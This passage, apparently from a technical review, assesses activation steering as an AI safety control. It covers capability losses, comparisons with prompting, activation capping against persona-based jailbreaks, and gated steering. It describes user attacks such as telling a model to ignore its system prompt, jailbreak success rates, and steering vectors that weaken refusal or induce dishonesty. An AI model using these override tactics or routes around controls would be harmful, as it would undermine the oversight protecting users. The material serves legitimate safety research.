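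The seven behaviour tests used pairs of fixed answers. To see whether the effects carried over to ordinary writing, Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, again at the 3-point settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each response from 0 to 4 without being shown which model or setting had produced it.

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
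| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering towards refusal did not make the models refuse more. The hallucination result is worse for the case that steering can serve as a safety control, because steering against hallucination left the average hallucination score slightly higher than no steering. The same vectors had worked on multiple-choice questions, including TruthfulQA, a separate test of common misconceptions, where 7 of 8 combinations of model and steering direction shifted results as intended. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only 24 prompts per behaviour and the judge was not checked against human ratings. But a developer who submitted only the multiple-choice results would be claiming a benefit that might not appear in ordinary use.

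Llama 3.1 was still generating text after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before scoring, so the averages in the table leave out the most obvious failures. A developer would have no reason to make a model hallucinate more, but might well want one that refuses fewer harmless requests. A multiple-choice benchmark couldn't reveal this failure to stop, because it doesn't test whether a model can end a response.

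### Persona vectors and steering during training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also tracked MMLU scores as the steering coefficient rose, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Its results are easy to misapply because they cover two procedures that reduce performance by different amounts.

Inference-time steering subtracts the trait's vector while the model is answering users. Preventative steering adds the vector while developers fine-tune the model on data that would otherwise teach it the trait. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the model can fit the data without shifting its weights as far toward the trait. Developers then remove the vector, and the finished model runs without steering.

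The researchers reported little or no loss on MMLU from preventative steering. One reader objected that, for the evil trait, a coefficient of 1.0 appeared to lower the evil score from about 90% to about 50% but also lower the MMLU score from about 58% to about 50%. If so, the loss of about 8 points would be larger than "little or no" and would exceed every budget in Raj's study.

Later experiments mostly support the researchers, at least for other traits and datasets. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 1,000 facts too recent for it to know. This raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but learning to state unfamiliar things also made it hallucinate more. Chen and Arditi then used each procedure at the coefficient that brought hallucination back to its original level.

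| Procedure | Coefficient | Accuracy on the new facts | Effect on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 93% | Starting point for comparison |
| Inference-time steering | 2.0 | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% | Preserved |

Inference-time steering undid most of the intended effect of fine-tuning. Chen and Arditi suggest that the model represents newly learned facts and confident inventions in similar ways. If so, a vector that suppresses one will also suppress the other, which would explain the result. They also tried preventative steering while training on data that did not teach the unwanted traits, and found a negligible effect on MMLU scores.

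*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), an audit by a separate group, reached a similar result. The group raised the coefficient from 0 to 3 while fine-tuning three models on data that taught sycophancy or hallucination. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any sweep, although the models' refusal of harmful requests sometimes changed a great deal. The audit did not include the evil trait, so it does not address the original objection. Each sweep also started from a model that had already been fine-tuned, so any capability lost through the fine-tuning itself would not show up as a loss from steering.

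The low performance losses from preventative steering, which is applied during training, don't show how much performance a model loses when it is steered at inference time. A developer who cited them in support of an inference-time control would be relying on evidence about a different intervention, as would a critic who used the fall to 37% as an argument against steering during training.

### The shape of the curve

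In most of these sweeps, capability changes little near zero, then falls steeply, and levels off only when little remains. The small initial change agrees with the quadratic loss that theory predicts for weak steering, but how flat the curve looks depends on the test. The GSM8K results suggest that multiple-choice scores can stay nearly level at strengths where performance on longer tasks has begun to fall, and small question sets make any curve look flatter than it is.

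As steering gets stronger, the target behaviour often increases and then fades. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers. On average, the behaviour peaked at a low or moderate coefficient, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Past the peak, stronger steering therefore reduces both the target behaviour and the quality of the answers, as Xu and colleagues' formula predicts.

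The height and position of the peak depended on the kind of behaviour. Stylistic behaviours and personas such as pirates reached the highest peaks at modest coefficients, and a few formatting habits kept improving with stronger steering. Personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and faded sooner. This counts against steering as a safety control, which would usually target misaligned behaviours, although Bas and Novak were strengthening these behaviours and a safety vector would suppress them. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples kept working at higher coefficients.

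A developer could do much less testing if some property of the vector predicted how well it would steer. Across the 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how well a vector steered and how far apart its positive and negative examples were. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* had found that better-separated examples make steering more reliable. The two studies used different behaviours and measures, which may explain the disagreement. For now, a developer can't rely on separation in place of a sweep of steering strengths.

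Results at low steering strengths, where capability loss is small, can also be misleading. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" and saw the behaviour increase, dip and then increase again. They read the outputs and found that much of the first increase came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judging model had counted as evil. A stricter prompt for the judge removed most of that increase. A developer looking for a strong effect at a low strength could easily choose a setting based on a false increase like this one.

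A small change in which layer is steered can matter as much as a change in steering strength. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used steering to make Llama 3.3 70B compassionate again after a system prompt had told it to be dismissive. When every token was steered equally, layer 29 of the model's 80 worked best. Beyond layer 30, high steering strengths severely damaged coherence.

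Herbster and colleagues' results are also evidence against treating fluent writing as a sign that capability is intact. They chose settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of its normal level, but uniform steering still lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers. At higher strengths, the scores collapsed. The model had 70 billion parameters, so the problem isn't confined to the small models that most of these studies use.

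Even with the model, layer and coefficient fixed, steering can reduce coherence much more for one trait than for another. Tang and colleagues subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models at inference time. At a coefficient of 3, coherence stayed above 89% in five of the six combinations of model and vector. In the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B with the hallucination vector, it fell to 40%, although the sycophancy vector did no comparable damage at the same layer of that model. The two vectors may have differed in length, in which case equal coefficients produced unequal values of η.

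Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-stage search that fits this evidence. The developer first finds the strength at which the output visibly breaks down, for instance by collapsing onto a few words, and then looks below that point for the strongest effect on the behaviour that stays within a set limit on quality. They suggest measuring quality with cross-entropy, but Raj's findings are a reason to add multi-step problems and free-form answers. The strength found this way holds only for one vector at one layer of one model, so a regulator could require developers to run this search but could not sensibly write a single strength into a rule.

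## Experiments that compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning

A search over steering strengths shows how much a vector reduces performance, but not whether another method would change the behaviour as much with a smaller loss. If one sentence in a system prompt reduces sycophancy as much as a steering vector does and leaves MMLU scores unchanged, a developer will struggle to justify a 3-point loss from steering. Such a feasible alternative also matters in product liability law. This section mainly compares the methods by capability loss. Prompting and steering both add little computation, while fine-tuning needs a training run for each behaviour but can leave the finished model as fast as before.

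### How prompting became the baseline

*AxBench* compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a large scale in January 2025. Each method had to bring a concept, taken from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, into answers to unrelated instructions. For prompting, a second language model wrote an instruction for each concept, while the trained methods learned from up to 144 examples. A judge rated each response from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, its relevance and its fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

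On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, prompting averaged 0.89, the best fine-tuning method, LoReFT, averaged 0.74, and the best steering method averaged 0.54. Steering by adding a difference of average activations, the approach behind contrastive activation addition, scored 0.24, and steering with sparse-autoencoder features scored 0.17. The distinction between fine-tuning and steering is unclear here because LoReFT learns edits to activations, and Yang and colleagues later classed it as steering. Under their classification, the best steering method scored 0.74, ahead of the 0.62 for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights.

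Later methods narrowed the gap. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used pairs of responses to train vectors that favour the response containing a given concept over the one without it. On Gemma 2 2B, their vector scored 0.76 at the better of two layers, against 0.70 for a prompt. On Gemma 3 27B, the prompt scored 1.55 and the vector 1.27. These results count against steering in large models, which safety rules are most likely to cover.

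*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that prompts also work by changing activations, and trains a steering method to copy those changes with an intervention that varies from token to token. The method compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench* and on personas, but prompting stayed ahead on IFEval, whose instructions were too complex for a single direction to represent. The low score for sparse autoencoders on *AxBench* is also disputed. *AxBench* attributed it partly to poor feature labels, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

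### A commercial tool at its default setting

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steered model can still answer exam questions, which none of these scores measures. It used Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The user types a request such as "be funny". Auto Steer then generates examples that do and don't fit the request, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them, optimises a value for each feature and returns a short list of edits to apply.

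The researchers chose 14 behaviours and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and told Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B to reason in writing before answering. For each behaviour, the models answered every question under four conditions: with no mention of the behaviour, with a request for it in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses for coherence and for the behaviour on scales up to 5.

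| Model and measure | No request | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 8B, coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| 70B, coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |

On the 8B model, Auto Steer scored 0.36 points higher than the prompt on behaviour but 19.9 percentage points lower on accuracy. For some behaviours, accuracy was far below the average. Steering the 8B model to be "educational" cut its accuracy to 24.7%, "humorous" to 32.2% and "emotional" to 33.3%, while "concise" and "diplomatic" left it at about 61%. On the 70B model, "motivational" cut accuracy to 36.3%. Sprejer and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the way Auto Steer intervenes, because being educational should not stop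 a model from answering exam questions, and prompts requesting the same behaviours did no comparable harm.

The prompt preserved accuracy, but on the 70B model it raised the average behaviour score by only 0.02 points. This is partly because answers to exam questions are already professional and analytical, which leaves some behaviours little room to increase. The experiment shows that Auto Steer reduced accuracy, but it doesn't show that the prompt achieved the same change in behaviour on the 70B model with a smaller loss.

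The size of the accuracy loss also depends on the scoring. Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag. They found that missing tags went with incoherent text, so those responses would probably have been of little use to a user. Still, the 19.9-point loss includes both wrong answers and answers that the scoring program couldn't find, and a developer might recover some of the missed answers by fixing the format. With 171 questions, the margin of error for a single behaviour is about 7 points. The collapses are far larger than that, but a drop from 64% to 61% could be chance.

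The behaviours also do not look much like the targets of a safety control. Ten of the 14 are matters of style. The researchers class the other four (persuasive, emotional, authoritative and misleading) as safety-relevant, but they steered the models towards these behaviours, and a developer would steer away from them. Steering a model to be misleading ought to make it give more wrong answers if the steering works.

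Finally, the study tested only Auto Steer, at the vendor's default strength. Accuracy losses grow steeply with strength, so a weaker setting might have kept much of the accuracy, but it might also have lost the advantage on behaviour. The results are good evidence against using Auto Steer at its default strength, but much weaker evidence about steering in general.

### Twenty-three methods and eleven side effects

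In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a broader comparison. They used SteerScope, their suite of 15 metrics, to evaluate 23 methods, including two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They avoided the problem of a single default by testing each adjustable method over a range of strengths, using concepts from the same source as *AxBench*. On both models, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without also causing more side effects.

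That result rests on a composite of eleven metrics. Two are judge scores for relevance and fluency. Five are tests of ability or truthfulness: MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), easy problems from the MATH benchmark, IFEval and TruthfulQA. Two measure social bias, and the last two measure how often the model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. For each metric j, the researchers calculate

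dⱼ = (score without steering − score with steering) / range of the metric

and reverse the sign where a higher score is worse. The composite is the plain average, (d₁ + … + d₁₁)/11, so a value of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by an average of 10% of their ranges.

Suppose steering lowers relevance from 1.9 to 1.5 on its 2-point scale, lowers MMLU accuracy from 60% to 55%, raises compliance with harmful requests from 10% to 20%, and changes nothing else. The three values of d are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.10, and the composite is 0.35/11, or about 0.03. The 5-point loss on MMLU adds less than 0.005 to the composite. An improvement on one metric can also cancel a loss on another. The composite is therefore useful for ranking methods but unsuitable as a safety limit. Raj's rule of judging by the worst benchmark result is much safer for that purpose.

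To test whether the ranking depends on weighting the metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any rival had both a stronger effect and a lower composite than the prompt. When all weightings were equally likely, no rival did in 99.8% of draws on the 2B model and 99.9% on the 9B model. When the draws put most of the weight on a few metrics, those shares fell to 88.6% and 92.1%. The ranking is therefore robust for anyone who cares about most of the metrics, but someone who cares almost entirely about one or two, such as harmful compliance, would need to look at those results separately.

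The prompt passes this test because no rival had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects. A rival with a stronger effect and more side effects can also pass, so the prompt isn't necessarily the best choice for every purpose. The next table shows six methods on Gemma 2 9B, each at the strength with the best overall score. The figures are changes from the unsteered model on 2-point scales, and the other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

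| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Fixed prompt with the concept inserted | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| A-PSR (steering trained to copy a prompt) | 1.41 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Wu and colleagues' trained vector | 1.39 | 1.34 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
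| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

A-PSR is the method from *Steer Like the LLM*, applied at every layer. In English it had a much larger effect than LoRA for about the same loss of relevance, so steering now competes well with at least LoRA fine-tuning. A-PSR still lost more relevance than the prompt written for each concept, and its composite side effect was 0.12. A developer also has to write a prompt that works before A-PSR can be trained to copy it.

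Methods that learn by training generally had better trade-offs than those that only compute a direction from recorded activations. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training penalises bad outputs, whereas computing a difference of averages doesn't limit the vector's other effects. Raj's results come from contrastive activation addition, one of the simpler designs, so better designs might achieve a larger effect within the same budgets. They also need more data. The difference of averages kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, while A-PSR and LoRA needed many more.

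Tests carried out only in English can miss some of the capability lost to steering. In other languages, the concept gains barely changed, but all six methods in the table lost more relevance. On the 2B model, 11 of the 13 methods with a clear effect lost more relevance outside English, and 9 lost more fluency. The fluency loss from the difference of averages more than doubled, from 0.26 to 0.58. A model could therefore stay within a limit on capability loss in English but exceed it for Korean users, while the steering still appears to work.

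Weak steering sometimes raised scores on tasks it was not meant to affect. On the 2B model, steering weakly towards some concepts improved MMLU accuracy, and the gains disappeared or turned into losses when the researchers reversed the direction. Reversing the direction would not matter if the steering were only a random disturbance, so the directions for the concept and the task probably overlap. Because these gains depend on the concept, a developer can't count on them.

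SteerScope also has limits. It tests putting a concept into an answer, which is a different task from making a model less sycophantic. Its two models are small, and the researchers applied most methods at layer 20 in both, although the best layer may differ between methods. The judge's ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human raters agreed with each other, but the correlation was only 0.58 and was based on five people who each rated 30 responses.

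There is even less evidence on fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues trained all the weights for only 20 concepts, with 72 positive examples for each, which is far from the safety training that developers give commercial models. The survey *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes steering as comparable to fine-tuning for sycophancy, with general knowledge preserved. It relies on an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, but subtracting the sycophancy vector in that experiment lowered the average MMLU score by more than a 3-point budget would allow. These comparisons mostly don't test whether adding steering to good safety training has any benefit, or how much it would lower performance.

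### A prompt combined with a weak push

A developer can combine steering with prompting. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested steering, prompting and both together on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used difference-of-averages vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability on thirteen models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

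Summaries are a good test of side effects because a reader can compare them with the original text. In one test, the researchers steered towards simpler or more complex language and had GPT-5 mini score 250 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness to the source | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
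| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A steering strength of 0.5 made the summaries about as simple as they ever became, with almost no loss of quality, and stronger steering only lowered their quality.

As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the steering, then repeated words associated with it. For example, one news story reported that the airline Finnair had backtracked on a claim about its flights over Ukraine after criticism on social media. When the researchers steered Llama 3.2 1B towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, its summary falsely described people praising the airline for reassuring passengers. Invented facts are more dangerous than repetition in a deployed model, because the text can still read well.

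Prompting had a negligible effect on text quality. It gave weaker control than steering in small models but roughly equal control in larger ones. In the small models, steering's advantage came mostly at steering strengths that reduced text quality. On Llama 3.2 1B, an encouraging prompt raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering reached 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2.

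Combining steering with prompting worked best, provided the steering was weak. With a matching prompt, Gemma 3 12B needed a steering strength of only 0.5 to move average sentiment by about 0.5, while steering alone needed about 1.5. Above a strength of 1, the combination damaged summaries more than steering alone did, so a developer who adds a prompt should reduce the steering strength. This pattern helps to explain why the 8B model in Sprejer and colleagues' study was still more than 13 points less accurate with the combination than with the prompt alone, because they added the prompt but left Auto Steer at its default strength.

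Braun and colleagues found no measurable benefit from steering against toxicity because the unsteered summaries contained almost none. The experiment therefore can't show whether combining weak steering with a prompt would suppress harmful behaviour that a model does exhibit.

### What steering can do that a prompt can't

Supporters of steering can accept most of these results and still argue that it has three advantages. One is adjustable strength. A developer whose model loses more than the 3 points allowed can reduce α and test again, but a prompt has no such setting. The evidence for this is good, since the effects on sentiment and readability changed gradually, on average, across a wide range of strengths. But the advantage is limited because prompts can also be more or less forceful. Of the two prompts in SteerScope, the blunter one had a larger effect on the 9B model and did more damage.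 Being able to reduce the loss from steering also matters little if a prompt causes hardly any loss.

Steering can also produce stronger effects than prompting. A-PSR expressed concepts more strongly than the carefully written prompt on both Gemma models, and Auto Steer scored higher than the prompt on behaviour. But the blunt prompt slightly exceeded A-PSR on the 9B model, and prompting improved more with model size than steering did in experiments by Braun and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues. This advantage is well supported for small models, but for large ones it depends on the method and on how much damage the developer will accept.

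Steering's most important advantage as a safety control is that a user can't override a vector by telling the model to ignore it, as they can try to do with a system prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this by using prompts and vectors to suppress behaviours, scoring the results from 0 to 2.

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B, prompt | Gemma 3 12B, steering | Gemma 3 27B, prompt | Gemma 3 27B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
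| The user does not challenge the rule | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.26 | 1.03 |
| The user tells the model to ignore the system prompt | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

The two rows use different sets of concepts, so only scores within the same row are comparable. Prompting scored higher with cooperative users, but steering scored clearly higher when users tried to talk the model out of its instructions. Repeating the system prompt after the user's message lowered prompting's scores against this attack further, to 0.17 and 0.14. The larger model was easier to talk out of its instructions, probably because it was better at following the user's. If that trend continues, the case for a control outside the conversation will get stronger as models improve, even though prompting works better for cooperative users.

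This is the best evidence in these studies for using steering as a safety control, but it is narrow. The second row covers 20 simple rules, similar to requiring a telephone number, and no dangerous behaviours. The attacks were instructions to disobey the system prompt, so they targeted the prompt and not the steering vector. An attacker who knew about the steering could try something else. Against a different attack, where the user fills the prompt with examples that break the rule, steering did no better than a system prompt placed after the user's message, although that placement tended to leak the prompt's contents. The results also depended on the layer. On Gemma 2 9B, steering scored 0.95 against the direct attack at layer 20 but 0.52 at layer 31, slightly below the prompt's score of about 0.56.

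A steering vector that still works when a user writes "ignore your instructions" can also affect a model's other defences. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, because the vectors partly overlapped with the direction that controls refusal. A developer who chooses steering because users might try to override a prompt therefore has to check that the vector hasn't made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

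## Experiments with steering that acts only when it is needed

Most of the losses reported so far come from steering that changes every token, including tokens unrelated to the target behaviour. If most requests are harmless, a control that leaves them alone should avoid most of the loss. For example, if uniform steering lowers accuracy by 10 points, a selective version that acts on only 5% of harmless requests would lower average accuracy on harmless requests by about 0.5 points, although accuracy on that 5% may still be 10 points lower.

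Selective steering needs a trigger that decides from the model's activations whether to steer. Steering harmless requests by mistake brings back the capability loss, while any harmful request the trigger misses gets no correction. If a trigger catches 80% of harmful requests and steering corrects 75% of those, harmful responses fall by 60%, and stronger steering cannot raise that reduction above 80%.

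### Activation capping

Chat models can play many characters, and developers train them to default to a helpful assistant. Some jailbreaks work by telling the model to be someone else, such as a hacker with no scruples. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from its default character and built a control that limits the movement.

The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and then answer the same questions as the default assistant. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers that a judging model rated as fully in character. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Contrastive activation addition uses the same method, and here role-playing serves as the opposite behaviour.

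Activation capping then applies this rule at each chosen layer:

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation and v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1. The projection h·v measures how far the activation extends along the axis, and τ (tau), called the cap, is the minimum allowed projection. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 2, then h·v − τ is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, then h·v − τ is positive, so the rule leaves the activation unchanged. The rule never changes the part of the activation perpendicular to the axis.

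Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 answers, some in character and some not, and tried setting τ at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the answers' projections. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability. Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

The 25th percentile, where the cap is set, is close to the average projection of the model's ordinary assistant answers, so many ordinary answers probably fall a little below the cap and receive a small push. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes capping slightly differently, as a light-touch method that leaves most behaviour alone. If many ordinary answers are pushed, capping may do little harm to performance partly because its corrections are small, and not only because they are rare.

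The safety test used 1,100 combinations of a persona-based jailbreak and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. The capability tests were IFEval (541 problems), MMLU Pro (1,400), GSM8K (1,000) and EQ-Bench (171), which measures emotional intelligence. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's own summary) with no measured loss of capability, and some settings slightly improved the benchmark scores. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so even after a 60% reduction about 26% to 35% would still work.

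### Why "no measured loss" is weaker than it sounds

Lu and colleagues chose the cap and the layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks on which they reported results. They later checked the chosen setting on a handful of conversations, but not on new benchmark questions. This matters because most of the settings that had met a 1-point budget in Raj's experiments failed it when he retested them on new questions.

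Selection of this kind cannot explain a 60% fall in harmful responses, but it could hide a capability loss of about a point, because chance alone can move accuracy on 1,000 maths problems by that much. The researchers also ranked settings by the sum of the changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The results are good evidence that the loss is small, but they don't show that it is zero or settle whether capping meets a 1-point budget.

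The software that runs the model can affect scores as much as the cap does. In a related experiment, Lu and colleagues switched to a faster program for running the models, and scores were consistently 2% to 3% worse. A drop of that size could account for most of an allowed 3-point loss, so a developer needs to measure the loss on the software that will serve users.

The choice of benchmarks also favours capping, because none of the four tests fiction. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code, but moved away from it when users shared their feelings, asked about the model's nature or requested a particular literary voice. The cap would therefore affect a novelist who wants a convincing villain more often than a programmer.

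A safety control should catch some of that drift. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, the replies identified serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Case studies like this show that capping can help in ordinary conversations as well as against jailbreaks, but there are too few to tell how often. The researchers also did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length.

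### Moving only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary

Capping raises a low projection only to the minimum. Herbster and colleagues tested two methods that push it further. They trained one classifier to separate the activations of honest and dishonest answers, and another to separate those of compassionate and dismissive answers. Each classifier supplies a steering direction and a boundary m, and the methods act only on tokens whose projection is below m.

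- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) moves every such token to the same target, well inside the aligned region.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α(m − ρ) to a token with projection ρ. When α is 1, this reflects the token across the boundary.

The next table applies each rule to three tokens, with a boundary of 5 and an invented StTP target of 9.

| Projection before steering | Uniform push of 3 | Capping at 5 | StTP | StMP, α = 1 |
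|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 4.9 | 7.9 | 5 | 9 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The middle row shows the main difference between the two new methods. StMP barely changes a token just below the boundary, which is a doubtful case, while StTP moves it as far into the aligned region as any other token it steers.

Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.3 70B with system prompts that told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. Without steering, the model scored 24 for honesty and 25 for compassion under the malicious prompts, compared with 93 and 81 under normal prompts. The MMLU columns show the change in points from the unsteered score of 82.2.

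| Method | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform steering | 75 | about −13 | 78 | about −7 |
| StTP | 77 | −16.4 | 75 | −3.9 |
| StMP | 62 | −3.3 | 71 | −0.1 |

These settings were chosen without regard to capability, so the MMLU losses don't have the selection problem that affects the capping results. StMP lowered MMLU far less than uniform steering did, but it also restored less honesty, so some of its advantage may come from being a weaker intervention. Its MMLU loss at the honesty setting is still slightly above a 3-point limit.

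StTP's 16-point loss on Llama occurred because its trigger fired on harmless text. The activations of neutral tokens, such as those in MMLU questions, lay near or below the honesty boundary. The classifier had learned only to separate honest answers from dishonest ones, and exam questions are neither. StTP therefore pushed many of these tokens a long way. The problem did not arise on Qwen3.6 27B, where StTP stayed within about 0.6 MMLU points of the unsteered model for honesty and 2.5 for compassion. Testing only on Qwen would not have revealed the loss on Llama.

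Two tests of open-ended answers gave a similar ranking. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations scored by a language model, StMP stayed close to the unsteered score with both vectors, while StTP declined with the honesty vector. AlpacaEval compares the steered model's answers with the unsteered model's, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. In a further test with an anti-toxicity vector, StMP's win rate stayed between 49% and 53% at every strength, and StTP's between 44% and 51%. The win rate for uniform steering fell to 37% at the weakest strength and 6% at the strength that Herbster and colleagues used to suppress toxicity. But they measured toxicity at layer 26 and win rates at layer 29, so no single setting produced both results.

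The honesty vector also worked on tests that were not used to design it. On MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, the share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP. In the deception game Among Us, the researchers steered only the two players who have to lie, and their opponents' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with StTP and 80% with StMP. The researchers attribute this to greater honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduced capability. But StTP with the same vector had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so part of the rise to 95% may reflect worse play, which makes the StMP result safer to rely on.

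Restricting steering to certain token positions worked much less well than restricting it by projection. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens the model generated, the honesty score fell from 77 to 42 with StTP and from 62 to 42 with StMP. Steering the prompt tokens apparently weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer.

### A gate that adjusts the strength

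Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS) replaces the yes-or-no trigger with a gate that can open partway. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, calculate

x′ = (1 − g)x + g·T(x)

where T(x) is the activation that some existing steering method would produce and g is a number between 0 and 1. If full steering would raise a projection by 3, a gate of 0.1 raises it by 0.3. A classifier at each layer sets g for each token according to how much its activation resembles those from undesired text. Developers can add the gate to most steering methods without changing them.

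The classifier learns from 32 examples of undesired text and 32 controls, which are neutral text that steering should leave unchanged. Including neutral text addresses the weakness that hurt StTP on Llama. However, the controls still have to resemble what users will write, and 32 sentences can't cover much of that.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested DSAS on toxicity in three small models. For each method, they chose the steering strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering the MMLU score by no more than 3% of its original value. The table shows results for contrastive activation addition with and without the gate.

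| Model | Toxicity, unsteered | Toxicity, steered | Toxicity, steered with DSAS | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | MMLU, steered with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 60.8% | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

The MMLU scores are almost the same with and without the gate because both versions were allowed the same loss of capability. DSAS lost less on harmless text, so it could steer toxic text more strongly. This comparison is fairer than most in this field because it holds the loss roughly equal and compares the benefit. However, the researchers chose the steering strengths on the same tests they reported, and none of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

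The best method still depends on how large a loss the developer will accept. CAST, an earlier method that makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to steer, reduced toxicity on Qwen 2.5 7B to 11.1% and left MMLU at 74.3%, slightly above the unsteered score. A developer who will accept a loss of at most 1 point would prefer it to the DSAS setting in the table, which lost 1.2 points. On Gemma 2 2B, however, CAST reduced toxicity only to 14.1%.

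### Choosing the least disruptive change

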